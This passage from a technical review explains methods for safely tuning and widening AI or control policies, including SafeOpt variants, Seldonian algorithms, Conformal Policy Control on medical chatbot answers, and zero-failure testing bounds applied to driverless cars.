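The weak point is the assumption that the true norm comes from the same distribution as the random ones. Tokmak and colleagues concede that satisfying it would require sampling from whatever process in nature produced the real function, which nobody can do. In their test on 200 artificial functions, the method underestimated the norm only twice. But they built those functions from the same kernel, with randomly placed components, much as the method builds its random functions, so the test shows that the estimate works when the assumption is roughly true.

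The method also estimates separate norms for small cubes around the settings already tried. A function may be roughest in unsafe areas that the algorithm never enters, so using one norm for the whole range would make the algorithm needlessly conservative elsewhere. Working in cubes also allows a finer grid of settings, which helps when there are many parameters.

The researchers tested the algorithm on six standard simulators, including a lunar lander and a four-legged "ant". They trained a controller in each simulator, changed the conditions, for example by adding wind, and then used the algorithm to tune a correction of one to eight numbers. It improved every controller without violating the safety limit. SafeOpt with a small guess for the norm often violated the limit, which for the lander meant crashing. With a large guess, SafeOpt mostly explored too little or stopped early. On a real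 Furuta pendulum, the algorithm tuned two controller parameters in 30 safe trials.

### Sampling the noise or the function

Two later methods use the *scenario approach*, a control engineering technique that draws many random examples of an unknown quantity and sets a limit large enough to contain them.

*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (December 2025) applies scenario programming to the noise. SafeOpt assumes that large measurement errors are rare, and equally rare at every setting. Radar readings and network delays can break this assumption. The new method instead requires a noise model that a computer can sample. With one function to learn and the paper's parameters, it draws 71 noise values in the first round and uses the largest as its noise limit. There is still a probability of up to 10 per cent that this limit is too small for the actual noise.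 The method also needs the exact norm of g, so it doesn't solve the harder problem of what to do when that norm is unknown.

In a synthetic test with noise that grew with the setting and had frequent large errors, the new method stayed safe while a standard one did not. However, the comparison favours the new method, because the standard one was set to expect noise of about 0.00001, when the actual scale was 0.1 at a setting of 0.5. Much of the failure may therefore come from the wrong noise level, not from the shape of the noise. The new method also tuned two parameters of a simulated Franka robot arm over 200 trials without a violation.

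The function-based method of Tokmak and colleagues (April 2026) computes its bounds from randomly generated functions. The user chooses fixed building blocks for these functions and a distribution for the blocks' weights. After each trial, the computer generates whole functions that match the readings and uses their highest and lowest values at each setting as the upper and lower bounds. The method requires no norm or Lipschitz constant, and the building blocks can include sudden jumps, which SafeOpt's usual models handle badly.

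In an example with 1,000 settings, the standard theory required a band built from 21,338 random functions, only 41 of which touched its edge. A refined theory that counts the functions touching the edge required 674, and its band was narrower over most of the range.

Tokmak and colleagues used this method on a real Furuta pendulum, requiring the arm to stay within 90 degrees and the pole within 45. The method found a much steadier controller in 20 trials without violating either limit. Its theorem covers each trial separately, so the 10 per cent chance of violation allowed in the experiments would permit an average of two violations in 20 trials. The theorem also assumes that the true function comes from the same procedure the user chose for generating functions. The researchers leave the effects of choosing the wrong procedure to future work.

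### Limiting the rate of violations

All of these methods need some correct description of g or of the noise. A version of SafeOpt by Zhang, Park and Simeone avoids this by allowing some violations and learning from them. Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, explain how it works and extend it. It uses *online conformal prediction*, which widens or narrows intervals according to how often they have recently failed. (Prinster and colleagues apply a related idea to whole policies.)

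The algorithm calculates β from a running score that rises after each violation and falls slightly after each safe trial. Suppose the user accepts violations in 10 of 100 trials, the score starts at zero and the update rate is 1. Then β also starts at zero, so the algorithm will try any setting whose estimate reaches the threshold. A violation in the first trial raises β to about 1.75, and ten safe trials then lower it to 0.14. If the first two trials both produce violations, β becomes infinite and the algorithm can try only settings in the seed set for the next 11 trials.

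Even if the kernel is wrong, the share of trials with violations over the full run stays within the user's limit, provided the algorithm can observe each violation. But the algorithm lowers β again after a series of safe trials, so it tends to commit about as many violations as the limit allows. It also treats slight and disastrous violations alike.

Avery and her co-authors extend the method to cases where "safe" means "not much worse than the standard treatment". A patient who receives a new blood pressure drug does not also receive the standard one, so nobody can directly compare how well the two work for that patient. The extended method uses earlier patients' data to calculate an upper limit on how well the standard drug would have worked, and counts a violation if the new drug falls too far short of that limit.

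The upper limit can be wrong, so the algorithm's target violation rate has to be lower than the rate the user accepts. If the user accepts 5 per cent and the upper limit fails 1 per cent of the time, the target becomes (0.05 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.01), or about 4 per cent. With four such estimates in one constraint, the target falls to about 1 per cent. The method also assumes that the earlier patients are comparable with the new ones, or that the researchers can weight the data to correct for the differences. If the weights are wrong, the upper limit fails more often.

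In tests with a chemical reaction simulator and a set of film ratings, the method kept violations below the permitted rate, while an ordinary optimiser far exceeded it. Avery and colleagues still warn that limiting the rate of violations is not enough for most high-risk uses, including medicine.

### Safety functions that change over time

SafeOpt never removes a setting from its safe set, which is dangerous if g can drift, as comfort may during months of rehabilitation. Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, deal with this in an algorithm called TVSafeOpt. The user supplies a limit L(t) on how much g can change at any setting between one time step and the next. The algorithm widens its old intervals by that amount before combining them with new ones, and certifies x′ only if some previously certified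 x satisfies

ℓ(x) − Lₓ·d(x, x′) − L(t) ≥ h

where Lₓ is the ordinary Lipschitz constant. Every setting has to pass this test again at each step, including those in the seed set.

In the stimulation example, suppose comfort can also drift by up to half a point a week, and the only reading is an exact 7 at 2 mA. After three weeks, possible drift has lowered the bound at 2 mA to 5.5. Subtracting another half point for the next week leaves 5, one point above the threshold, so the safe set extends a third of a milliamp each way. Two weeks later the set contains only 2 mA, and a week after that it is empty. Regular new readings would keep the set from shrinking like this.

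With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting that TVSafeOpt certifies is safe when it is certified. This theorem still assumes a valid norm bound, now for a function of both setting and time, and a limit on drift. A sudden change, such as a damaged electrode, could exceed that limit. TVSafeOpt stops when the safe set becomes empty, but the patient or machine still has to be in some state, so users need a shutdown procedure that is itself safe.

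Li and colleagues report that their algorithm was safer and performed better than SafeOpt on synthetic data, and that it operated safely in a case study of gas compressors. They also prove that it finds a nearly optimal setting, but the proof covers only periods when the function stops changing.

### Checking the assumption would require unsafe trials

A slope limit or norm bound is hard to check safely by collecting more data. Methods exist for estimating Lipschitz constants from measurements, but *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* rejects them for this purpose because each measurement is a trial, and the algorithm needs the constant to decide which trials are safe.

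Readings inside the safe set can disprove the assumption but never confirm it. The assumed Lipschitz constant L is too small if two readings differ by more than L times the distance between their settings plus twice the noise limit. But for any finite set of readings, some function matches them all and drops below the safety threshold just outside the safe set. Only the assumed value of L, or of the norm bound B, rules out that function, and testing this directly would mean trying settings that might be unsafe.

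More data from inside the safe set may even be misleading, because functions often become steep where they become unsafe. Tokmak and colleagues illustrate this with a system whose distance from its target is multiplied by a controller parameter a at every step. If an engineer tests values of a from 0.9 to 0.9999, starting one unit from the target, the distance after 100,000 steps is always less than 0.0001 units, so the results look almost flat. At a = 1.0001, the distance would be about 22,000 units.

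## Widening what a policy may do, using data from a safer one

All the methods so far depend on some assumption about how the world responds to untried settings. A different approach starts from how a system's own behaviour is about to change, which the system can calculate exactly. For example, a language model assigns a probability to every answer it could give, so the developers of a medical chatbot can calculate how much more often a new version would give a particular answer than the old version did, even though they may not know which of the new answers will be false.

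Prinster and colleagues use this knowledge to decide how far a new policy may depart from a *reference policy*, an existing policy whose risk the user already accepts. If the questions and the world stay the same, only the change of policy can change how often violations occur. The reference policy serves as the seed set, and the method requires no Lipschitz constant or norm bound for the safety function.

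### Reweighting old records

Let π₀(a) be the probability that the reference policy takes action a, π(a) the probability that the new policy takes it, and ℓ(a) the average loss that follows. The new policy's expected loss is

Σ π(a) ℓ(a) = Σ π₀(a) · [π(a)/π₀(a)] · ℓ(a)

The right-hand side multiplies and divides each term by π₀(a), which turns it into an average over actions the reference policy takes. We can therefore estimate it from records of the reference policy alone, if we weight each record by its *likelihood ratio*, π(a)/π₀(a).

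In an invented example, a system can take action A, which violates the safety limit 1 per cent of the time, or action B, which violates it 30 per cent of the time but is more useful.

| | Action A | Action B | Overall violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 90% | 10% | 3.9% |
| New policy | 20% | 80% | 24.2% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.22 | 8 | |

A typical log of 1,000 actions under the reference policy contains 9 violations from A and 30 from B. Counting each A violation 0.22 times and each B violation 8 times gives the new policy's true rate, 242 violations per 1,000 actions, without running that policy.

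The estimate is much less reliable than an ordinary average of 1,000 records, because it depends mostly on the 100 records of B. Each violation among those 100 moves the estimate by 0.8 percentage points, and would move it by 8 points if the log held only 100 actions.

When a policy takes several actions in a row, the ratios multiply. A sequence of ten B actions has a ratio of 8¹⁰, or about a billion, and the reference policy produces it once in ten billion attempts. Most logs contain no such sequence, so a reweighted estimate for long sequences is usually too low and very occasionally enormous.

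### Why the boldest safe-looking policy is a biased choice

Reweighting can estimate the risk of any candidate policy, so a developer might assess many candidates and deploy the most ambitious one that looks safe. Like SafeOpt's preference for settings with high lower bounds, that choice favours candidates whose risk the data happen to understate. Suppose 20 candidates are all slightly too risky, and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking safe by luck. If their errors are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will look safe and the developer will deploy a policy that is too risky.

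This is a form of what decision theorists call the *optimiser's curse*. Even if each estimate is right on average, the chosen one can still be too favourable, because a candidate is more likely to be chosen when its estimate has errors in its favour. Training can also introduce the bias before anyone compares candidates, because an optimiser that learns from noisy rewards shifts a policy towards actions that did well by chance, often ones with few records.

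Many training methods limit the damage a new policy can do by penalising it for differing from the old one. But the size of the penalty doesn't correspond to any particular violation rate. To find a setting that keeps violations below 5 per cent, a developer would normally have to try several and count the violations, which the penalty was supposed to prevent.

### Separate data for choosing and for testing

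One remedy is to test only a single policy, on data that played no part in choosing it. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, point out that testing two policies on the same data can double the error rate from δ to 2δ. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It puts a fifth of the recorded *trajectories* (complete sequences of states, actions and rewards) into a training set and the rest into a test set.
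2. It uses the training set to find the policy with the best predicted performance among those it expects to pass the test.
3. It uses the test set to calculate a lower confidence bound on that one policy's performance. If the bound reaches the level the user requires, the algorithm returns the policy.
4. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the old policy stays in use.

The algorithm has at most a δ probability of returning a policy below the required level. "Safe" means only that expected reward stays above that level, which was set to the old policy's estimated performance.

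They tried three ways of calculating the bound. Only one has an exact guarantee. It caps very large reweighted returns, which can only lower the average, so the bound stays valid. Of the other two, one assumes that the average follows a normal distribution, and the other estimates its distribution by resampling the data. Both need fewer trajectories, but their error rates can exceed δ. In Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a car with a weak engine must get up a hill, the exact method needed 900 trajectories to find an improvement.

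It needed only 400 when the algorithm also kept its candidates close to the old policy by mixing old and new behaviour in a proportion chosen by cross-validation. With an equal mixture, for example, an action that the old policy took 40 per cent of the time would be taken between 20 and 70 per cent of the time. Candidates closer to the old policy are less likely to look good in training and then fail the test.

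The researchers also ran the procedure repeatedly, with each accepted policy collecting data for the next test. After 200 Mountain Car trajectories, the two approximate methods scored about 0.6 when the original policy collected all the data, and between 0.7 and 0.86 when improved policies collected some of it. A better policy visits the situations that matter for judging still better ones, which tightens the bounds there.

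However, the guarantee weakens with repetition. The 2015 paper bounded the probability of accepting at least one bad policy in k rounds by 2δ. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ. With δ at 5 per cent, the bound for ten rounds is 50 per cent, whereas SafeOpt's δ covers the whole run.

The repeated experiments also reused old test data in later rounds. Those data had already influenced the choice of later policies, so the exact guarantee holds only until the policy first changes. Even so, the method accepted no bad policies in a small grid world or in a simulation built from a large company's advertising data, and its error rate in Mountain Car was below 0.6 per cent, compared with the 5 per cent allowed.

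*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) keeps the split between training and test data but calculates a lower bound on the *difference* between the new policy's performance and the baseline's. The new policy then has to beat the baseline on the same data rather than beat an earlier estimate of the baseline's performance.

### Letting the user define the harm

Because a policy that earns more reward can also do more harm, Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), extended the approach to any measure of undesirable behaviour that the user can calculate from records. They call an algorithm *Seldonian* if the solution it returns exceeds the user's limit on that measure with probability at most δ. The user must be able to recognise harm in a record, but doesn't need to know how harmful any particular policy is. Scoring each record 1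 if harm occurred and 0 if it didn't is enough.

Their main test of a policy used a simulator of type 1 diabetes. The policy set the insulin dose before each meal, and the Seldonian algorithm could change the policy only when there was enough confidence that low blood sugar would not become more common. For comparison, the researchers ran an ordinary algorithm whose reward included a penalty for low blood sugar. Over 200 trials, the ordinary algorithm often produced policies that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did, and it found improvements using one to five months of simulated data.

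The diabetes algorithm was *quasi-Seldonian*, meaning that it relied on assumptions that are not strictly true, such as that averages are normally distributed. Its lack of failures is good evidence that the approximation was adequate in this simulator, but δ was not a proven limit on its probability of failure. The framework also kept average errors in predicted university grades nearly equal for men and women, using data on 43,303 students in Brazil.

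An algorithm could satisfy the definition by never proposing anything. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier version of the framework, acknowledges this and relies on the designer's objective to reward algorithms that find solutions more often. Even a good Seldonian algorithm can be frustrating to use with a policy someone else trained, because it can certify or reject the policy but can't make a risky one safer.

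### Choosing how cautious to be

Conformal Policy Control, the method of Prinster and colleagues, moves a new policy closer to the reference policy until the estimated risk is acceptable. It also replaces the high-probability guarantee with a limit on average loss. Its statistical basis is a technique from *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) that is easiest to understand when the policy stays fixed.

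Suppose a chatbot gives every claim in an answer a confidence score and deletes claims below a cut-off. The user wants at most 10 per cent of answers to contain a false claim, and has 99 past answers that experts have checked. The method chooses the lowest cut-off at which at most 9 of those answers still contain a false claim. The limit is 9 because the method counts the next, unseen answer as if it also contained a false claim, which makes 10 out of 100.

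The proof treats the next answer as equally likely to be any of the 100. Someone who had checked all 100 could choose the lowest cut-off that leaves at most 10 bad answers, and the next answer would then have at most a 10 per cent chance of being bad. The method's cut-off is never lower than that one, because it counts the unseen answer as bad. Raising a cut-off can only remove claims, not introduce false ones, so the method's risk is also at most 10 per cent.

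The last step fails if greater caution can increase the loss. Suppose the loss is the *share* of remaining claims that are false, and an answer has two true claims and one false. If the false claim has the middle score, raising the cut-off past the lowest score removes a true claim and increases the share from a third to a half. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that with losses of this kind, the original method's expected loss can be arbitrarily close to the maximum.

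A cautious repair replaces each answer's loss with the worst loss it would have at that cut-off or any higher one. This restores the guarantee but often makes the system delete far more than necessary. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with averaging the losses first, then taking the worst average over the same cut-offs. The second method never gives a higher risk curve, and it can give a lower one because different answers can reach their worst losses at different cut-offs.

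Prinster and colleagues take the second approach. Their method starts at the most cautious cut-off, lowers it step by step, and stops before the average loss, including the imaginary worst case, exceeds α. Even this isn't enough by itself, as a version of their counterexample shows. In it, three equally likely cases have the losses below, the largest possible loss is 30 per cent, and α is 20 per cent.

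| Case | Level 1 (boldest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 (most cautious) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30% | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 15% | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 15% | 0 | 30% | 0 |

The method is given two of the cases and must choose a level for the third. With the imaginary 30 per cent added, a level passes if the two known losses total at most 30. If the method is given Y and Z, every level passes and it chooses level 1. If it is given X and Z, it chooses level 2, and if it is given X and Y, it chooses level 3. Each time, it chooses the level where the third case has its worst loss, 30 per cent.

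Replacing one case changes the chosen level, and each change affects the loss on the one case the method didn't see. But if the level barely changes when one case is replaced, and losses vary smoothly with the level, the expected loss can exceed α only slightly. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026), which appeared around the same time, builds its proof on the same idea and shows that the original guarantee is the special case in which this instability doesn't loosen the bound.

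### False claims in medical answers

Prinster and colleagues tested the extended method on medical questions from four existing collections. GPT-3.5-Turbo had written the answers, GPT-4o had split them into single claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo had judged whether a reference answer supported each claim. The loss was the share of retained claims that were unsupported. The researchers set the cut-off on 70 per cent of the data, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 25 random splits.

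For every tolerance from 0.5 to 10 per cent, the average share of unsupported claims stayed at or below the target. The method kept at least as many true claims as the cautious repair, and often many more. It also kept more than an older method with a high-probability guarantee. Losing those extra claims in exchange for that guarantee is reasonable for some uses but unnecessary for others.

The experiment filters the answers of a fixed model, so it does not test whether the method can control a changing policy. It also limits only the claims that GPT-3.5-Turbo marked as unsupported, so a false claim that it did not mark would not count. Deleting every claim from an answer gives a loss of zero, so the researchers also had to measure how many true claims remained.

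### Clipping the new policy

For an agent that acts, there is often no cut-off that makes a particular action safer. A protein that cells cannot produce stays impossible to produce whatever the designer's tolerance. Conformal Policy Control therefore leaves the losses alone and adjusts how often the agent takes each action. For a ratio limit r, the clipped policy takes action a with probability proportional to

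min(π(a), r · π₀(a))

A very low limit gives the reference policy, and a very high one gives the new policy. In the two-action example, a limit of 0.9 leaves A at 0.2 and cuts B from 0.8 to 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1). Dividing both by their sum, 0.29, gives probabilities of 69 per cent for A and 31 per cent for B. The risk is (0.2 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.3)/0.29, which is exactly 10 per cent.

| Ratio limit | Share of A | Share of B | Violation rate |
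|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 90% | 10% | 3.9% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 69% | 31% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 15.5% |
| 8 | 20% | 80% | 24.2% |

Even with a limit of 0.9, the clipped policy takes B about three times as often as the reference policy, because the limit applies before the division by 0.29.

The algorithm has no access to the violation rates in the table, so it estimates them from records. It starts with the lowest limit and weights each record by the clipped policy's probability of taking the recorded action, divided by that action's probability under the policies that produced the data. It also adds one imaginary action with the largest possible loss and weight. It repeats the calculation with successively higher limits until the weighted average loss exceeds α, then keeps the last limit that passed.

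The agent can then act by *rejection sampling*, drawing a proposed action from the new policy and accepting it with probability min(1, r · π₀(a)/π(a)). With a limit of 0.9, it accepts every A and about 11 per cent of Bs, so it draws between three and four proposals on average for each action it takes. This takes extra computing time but no retraining, and the user can change α later with the same two policies.

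### The theorem and what it averages over

Suppose the reference policy's true risk is at most α, losses lie between 0 and ℓₘₐₓ, and the lowest ratio limit passes the test. Prinster and colleagues prove that the clipped policy's expected loss is at most

α + max(α, ℓₘₐₓ − α) · s

where s measures instability. It is the average relative change in the chosen ratio limit when one record takes the place of another. With α = 0.1 and a largest loss of 1, an s of 0.05 raises the guaranteed limit from 10 to 14.5 per cent.

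This theorem does not need the medical experiment's assumption that losses vary smoothly. Clipping makes the *policy* vary smoothly, because doubling the ratio limit changes the probability of any action by at most a factor of two. This is the method's main advantage over SafeOpt, which assumes that an unknown function is smooth, something nearly impossible to check safely.

The theorem still leaves s, which can be large when data are scarce. Suppose a log contains 90 As with one violation and 10 Bs with three. With α = 0.1, the algorithm chooses a limit of 0.61. If one of the B violations had been a success, it would have chosen 0.94, which is about 50% higher. In a log ten times as long, with 9 violations among the As and 30 among the Bs, the same change would only move the limit from 0.86 to 0.90.

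The short log also shows what it means to control an average. The next table keeps the 90 As and their one violation but varies how many of the ten Bs turn out badly.

| Violations among ten Bs | Chance of this | Ratio limit chosen | True violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 8 (no clipping) | 24.2% |
| 1 | 12.1% | 1.98 | 15.4% |
| 2 | 23.3% | 0.94 | 10.2% |
| 3 | 26.7% | 0.61 | 7.8% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 0.46 | 6.4% |
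| 5 or more | 15.0% | 0.36 or less | 5.5% or less |

Averaged over all these possibilities, the true violation rate is about 9 per cent, within the tolerance of 10 per cent. But in 38 per cent of cases the user gets a policy whose rate is above 10 per cent and cannot tell this from the log. A Seldonian test with δ at 5 per cent would accept a policy above the limit at most 5 per cent of the time, though with so few records of B the user would usually have to keep the old policy.

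The theorem also assumes exact weights. When the records come from several rounds with different policies, calculating them requires summing over every possible order of the data, which takes too long. The practical version treats the past policies as one average policy and estimates the largest weight from a sample of actions, so the theorem does not strictly cover the multi-round experiments.

### Experiments with changing policies

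The first of these experiments concerned *active learning*, in which a model chooses its own training examples. It used three data sets, on robot-arm movement, noise from aircraft wings and the use of medical care. A learner began with 48 typical records and added ten more, one at a time, preferring those it was least certain about. The researchers marked records with unusual combinations of values as more likely to be infeasible, so a learner that preferred uncertain records would select them. With α at 20 per cent, Conformal Policy Control kept the violation rate at the target while the model's predictions improved.

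In some cases the controlled learner predicted better than the uncontrolled one. The researchers had given infeasible records much noisier labels, so a learner that avoided them got better data. Where the most informative examples are also the risky ones, staying safe would probably reduce accuracy somewhat.

The second experiment imitated the design of biological molecules. A small language model, with 14 million parameters, proposed sequences of 32 symbols. A synthetic function scored each sequence and rejected it as infeasible if certain symbols were next to each other, much as a laboratory might reject a protein that cells cannot make. The researchers trained the reference policy on improvements found by a simple evolutionary search. They then trained the model for 20 rounds on its own better and worse proposals, using a method chosen because it tends to produce infeasible sequences.

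Without control, more than 80 per cent of the model's proposals became infeasible. Conformal Policy Control kept this rate lower while scores continued to improve, and the runs with α above 0.6 slightly outperformed the uncontrolled run, probably because they wasted fewer evaluations. A tolerance of 60 per cent makes sense when a failure only wastes a test. The result gives little evidence of how much improvement would remain at the tolerances a hospital or an airline would accept.

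Another test added Conformal Policy Control to an ordinary optimiser on a two-dimensional function. With α at 40 per cent, the controlled version's violation rate stayed well below the tolerance at all three settings of the optimiser's randomness, while the optimiser alone exceeded it at all three. The controlled version also got about as much reward or slightly more. In all these experiments, a violation was a label in a data set or a simulation. The results therefore show that the calculation works under known conditions, but not how well anyone could record violations in a real deployment.

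### Individual cases, changing contexts and missing actions

An average over contexts can hide a group for whom the system is dangerous. If a medical chatbot gives a harmful answer to 2 per cent of common questions and 80 per cent of rare ones, and one question in ten is rare, its average rate of harmful answers is 9.8 per cent. The chatbot meets a tolerance of 10 per cent, but someone with a rare disease should not rely on it. The average also depends on the mix of questions, and would rise to 17.6 per cent if rare questions became twice as common.

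The method also requires the exact probability of each action under both policies. Language models can provide these probabilities, but a human doctor serving as the reference policy cannot. Developers could estimate the doctor's probabilities from past decisions, but errors in those estimates would undermine the guarantee.

Reweighting also cannot assess an action that the reference policy never takes. Suppose the new policy in the two-action example also takes a third action, C, one time in ten, and C always causes a violation. The old records contain no C, so the estimate leaves out all ten percentage points of extra risk and makes the policy look safer than it is. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues estimate reward instead of harm, and they scale rewards so that they are never negative. Leaving some out can therefore only lower the total, which makes their estimate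 more cautious.

Clipping prevents the agent from taking C at all, since r times zero is zero. The agent can change how often it does things that the reference policy already does, but it cannot do anything new. Most language models give almost every possible output some tiny probability, so clipping rules out almost no outputs entirely, though the records may still contain no example of a rare and harmful one. With a limit of 0.9 in the two-action example, an output that the reference policy produces once in a million times could occur at most about three times in a million. The clipped policy can then become the reference policy for the next round, so a rare output can become common over several rounds, but by then the records will probably include some examples of it.

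## How much failure-free operation a wider deployment needs

Reweighting old records works only if they contain some violations. SafeOpt gets even more information from each trial, because a comfort score of 7 against a threshold of 4 shows how much margin is left. When failures are rare and serious, the only data is often a count of trials without a failure. One driverless taxi trip without a death is very little evidence of how often the taxi would kill someone, so it takes an enormous number of such trips to support a claim about safety.

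### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails with the same probability p in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p with 95 per cent confidence, n must be large enough that a system with that rate would get through cleanly at most 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

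At 95% confidence, n trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/n, where the 3 is ln 20 rounded. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95 per cent confidence here means a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of operating this long without failure. It doesn't mean that the tested system has a 95 per cent chance of being better than the limit.

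The test also rejects many acceptable systems. A system that fails once in 20,000 trials, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing, a system must fail less than once in about 580,000 trials. Developers can plan a test that allows one failure, but it needs about 47,400 trials.

### Sharing the allowance among stages

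Suppose a developer widens a deployment in five stages, each adding tasks with their own failure rate. If all five rates are too high and each stage has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, the developer has a 23 per cent chance of approving at least one stage.

The developer can fix this by dividing the failure allowance among the stages, as was done earlier for the trials in a run. With 1 per cent for each of five stages, ln 100 replaces ln 20, and each stage needs about 46,000 clean trials instead of 30,000. The total rises from 150,000 to 230,000. The developer can also divide the allowance unequally. If the first stage gets 2.5 per cent and each later stage gets half the allowance of the one before, the developer can add stages indefinitely without the total exceeding 5 per cent. The first stage needs about 36,900 clean trials, and each later stage needs about 6,900 more than the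 one before.

The developer need not split the 5 per cent allowance if the stages follow one another, each uses fresh trials, and a failed test ends the expansion for good. To approve any unsafe stage, the developer would first have to approve the earliest unsafe one, and the chance of that is at most 5 per cent. But after a failed test, developers usually fix the fault and try again, so the allowance has to cover every attempt.

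### Stopping when the results look good

An ordinary test fixes the number of trials and the permitted number of failures in advance. Suppose a developer plans 30,000 trials with no failures allowed, sees one failure, and extends the test to 47,400 trials because a test of that length allows one. After a second failure, the developer extends it again. Each of these tests would be valid alone, but together they give an unsafe system several chances to pass. The table is for a system whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000.

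| Failures tolerated | Trials needed | Chance of passing this test alone | Chance of having passed by now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 5% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 5% | 7.6% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 5% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 77,500 | 5% | 10.8% |

A developer willing to continue for ever would be certain to pass eventually.

An *anytime-valid* test keeps its error limit no matter how often the developer checks the results or when they stop. One such test uses a score that starts at 1, like the noise quantity in Chowdhury and Gopalan's proof. Let p be the failure rate to rule out and q a lower rate the developer hopes the system achieves. Each clean trial multiplies the score by (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is slightly more than 1, and each failure multiplies it by q/p. If the true rate is p or higher, the score does not grow on average, so its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5 per cent.

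With p at 1 in 10,000 and q at 1 in 100,000, the score reaches 20 after about 33,300 clean trials, 11 per cent more than in the ordinary test. Each failure divides the score by ten, and making up the loss takes about 25,600 more clean trials. If q is zero, the test needs the original 30,000 trials, and a single failure reduces the score to zero permanently. A developer who would abandon the system at the first failure can therefore watch the results of an ordinary zero-failure test as they come in without weakening the test.

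### Hundreds of millions of miles

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure bound to driverless cars in a study for the RAND Corporation. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. A fleet would therefore need to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a fatality to show with 95 per cent confidence that its fatality rate was no higher. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites the result as evidence that road testing alone cannot establish safety before a car goes into wide use.

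That distance now looks achievable. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) reports that the total had passed 300 million by late October.

Kalra and Paddock's test requires a fleet to drive the full distance without a death. Waymo's published totals combine deaths with serious injuries. They imply about three such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. If one of the three was fatal, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. The evidence on the combined category is much stronger because serious injuries are more common than deaths. Three crashes in 271 million miles put the combined rate below about a seventh of the human benchmark, with 95 per cent confidence.

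The calculation also assumes that one unchanging system drove all the miles. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Sataua (2026) reports that Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, warns that constant changes to Waymo's software and vehicles make the record hard to interpret. A system with a good injury record can also fail repeatedly in other ways. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025 and paused them the following May after cars entered construction zones. It made corrections and gradually resumed the trips from late July. On 5 November 2026, three cars entered an active construction closure, and six days later California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo says nobody was hurt in the recent incidents, so they would not appear in its injury totals.

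### Reasoning from partial prior beliefs

The zero-failure bound leaves out what developers learned before the test, for example from simulation. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge in a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and then update the prior as results come in. But assessors can rarely justify a complete prior, so they often choose a mathematically convenient one. Zhao and colleagues warn that when the data contain few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on details of the prior that assessors could not justify.

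*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only beliefs that the assessor can defend. Of the priors that fit those beliefs, it uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent confident that a car's fatality rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. The worst prior puts 90 per cent of the probability at exactly a hundredth of the human rate and the other 10 per cent just above the human rate, where an unacceptable car is most likely to build up a clean record.

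The odds in favour of the car then start at 9 to 1, and 95 per cent confidence requires 19 to 1, so failure-free miles have to raise the odds by a factor of only 2.1. That takes 69 million miles, a figure Bishop and colleagues quote from earlier work. An assessor with 50 per cent prior confidence would need about 273 million miles, almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's answer, although they use "confidence" in the narrower sense.

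### Confidence bootstrapping

Even 69 million miles is far too many to require of a car that has not yet driven on a public road. Bishop and colleagues ask only how likely the system is to get through a limited period of future operation without a mishap. If that is likely enough, the operator runs the system for that period. Completing it without a mishap then supports a longer period or a larger fleet. They call this *confidence bootstrapping*.

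In the simplest case, an assessor begins with 90 per cent confidence that the system has no fault that could ever cause a mishap. The system has completed T trials cleanly and is about to attempt T more, which would double its exposure. If it does have a fault, it fails each trial with some unknown probability q. Let s = (1 − q)ᵀ be the chance that a faulty system gets through T trials. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a failure in the next T trials is

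0.1 · s · (1 − s) / (0.9 + 0.1 · s)

The assessor does not know q, so the method uses the value that makes this chance largest. Spreading the 10 per cent over several values of q cannot make the chance larger. The table shows the results for T = 10,000.

| Failure rate if faulty | Chance that a faulty system passed 10,000 trials | Chance of a failure in the next 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.0005% |
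| 1 in 5,000 | 14% | 1.3% |
| 1 in 14,000 | 49% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 0.9% |

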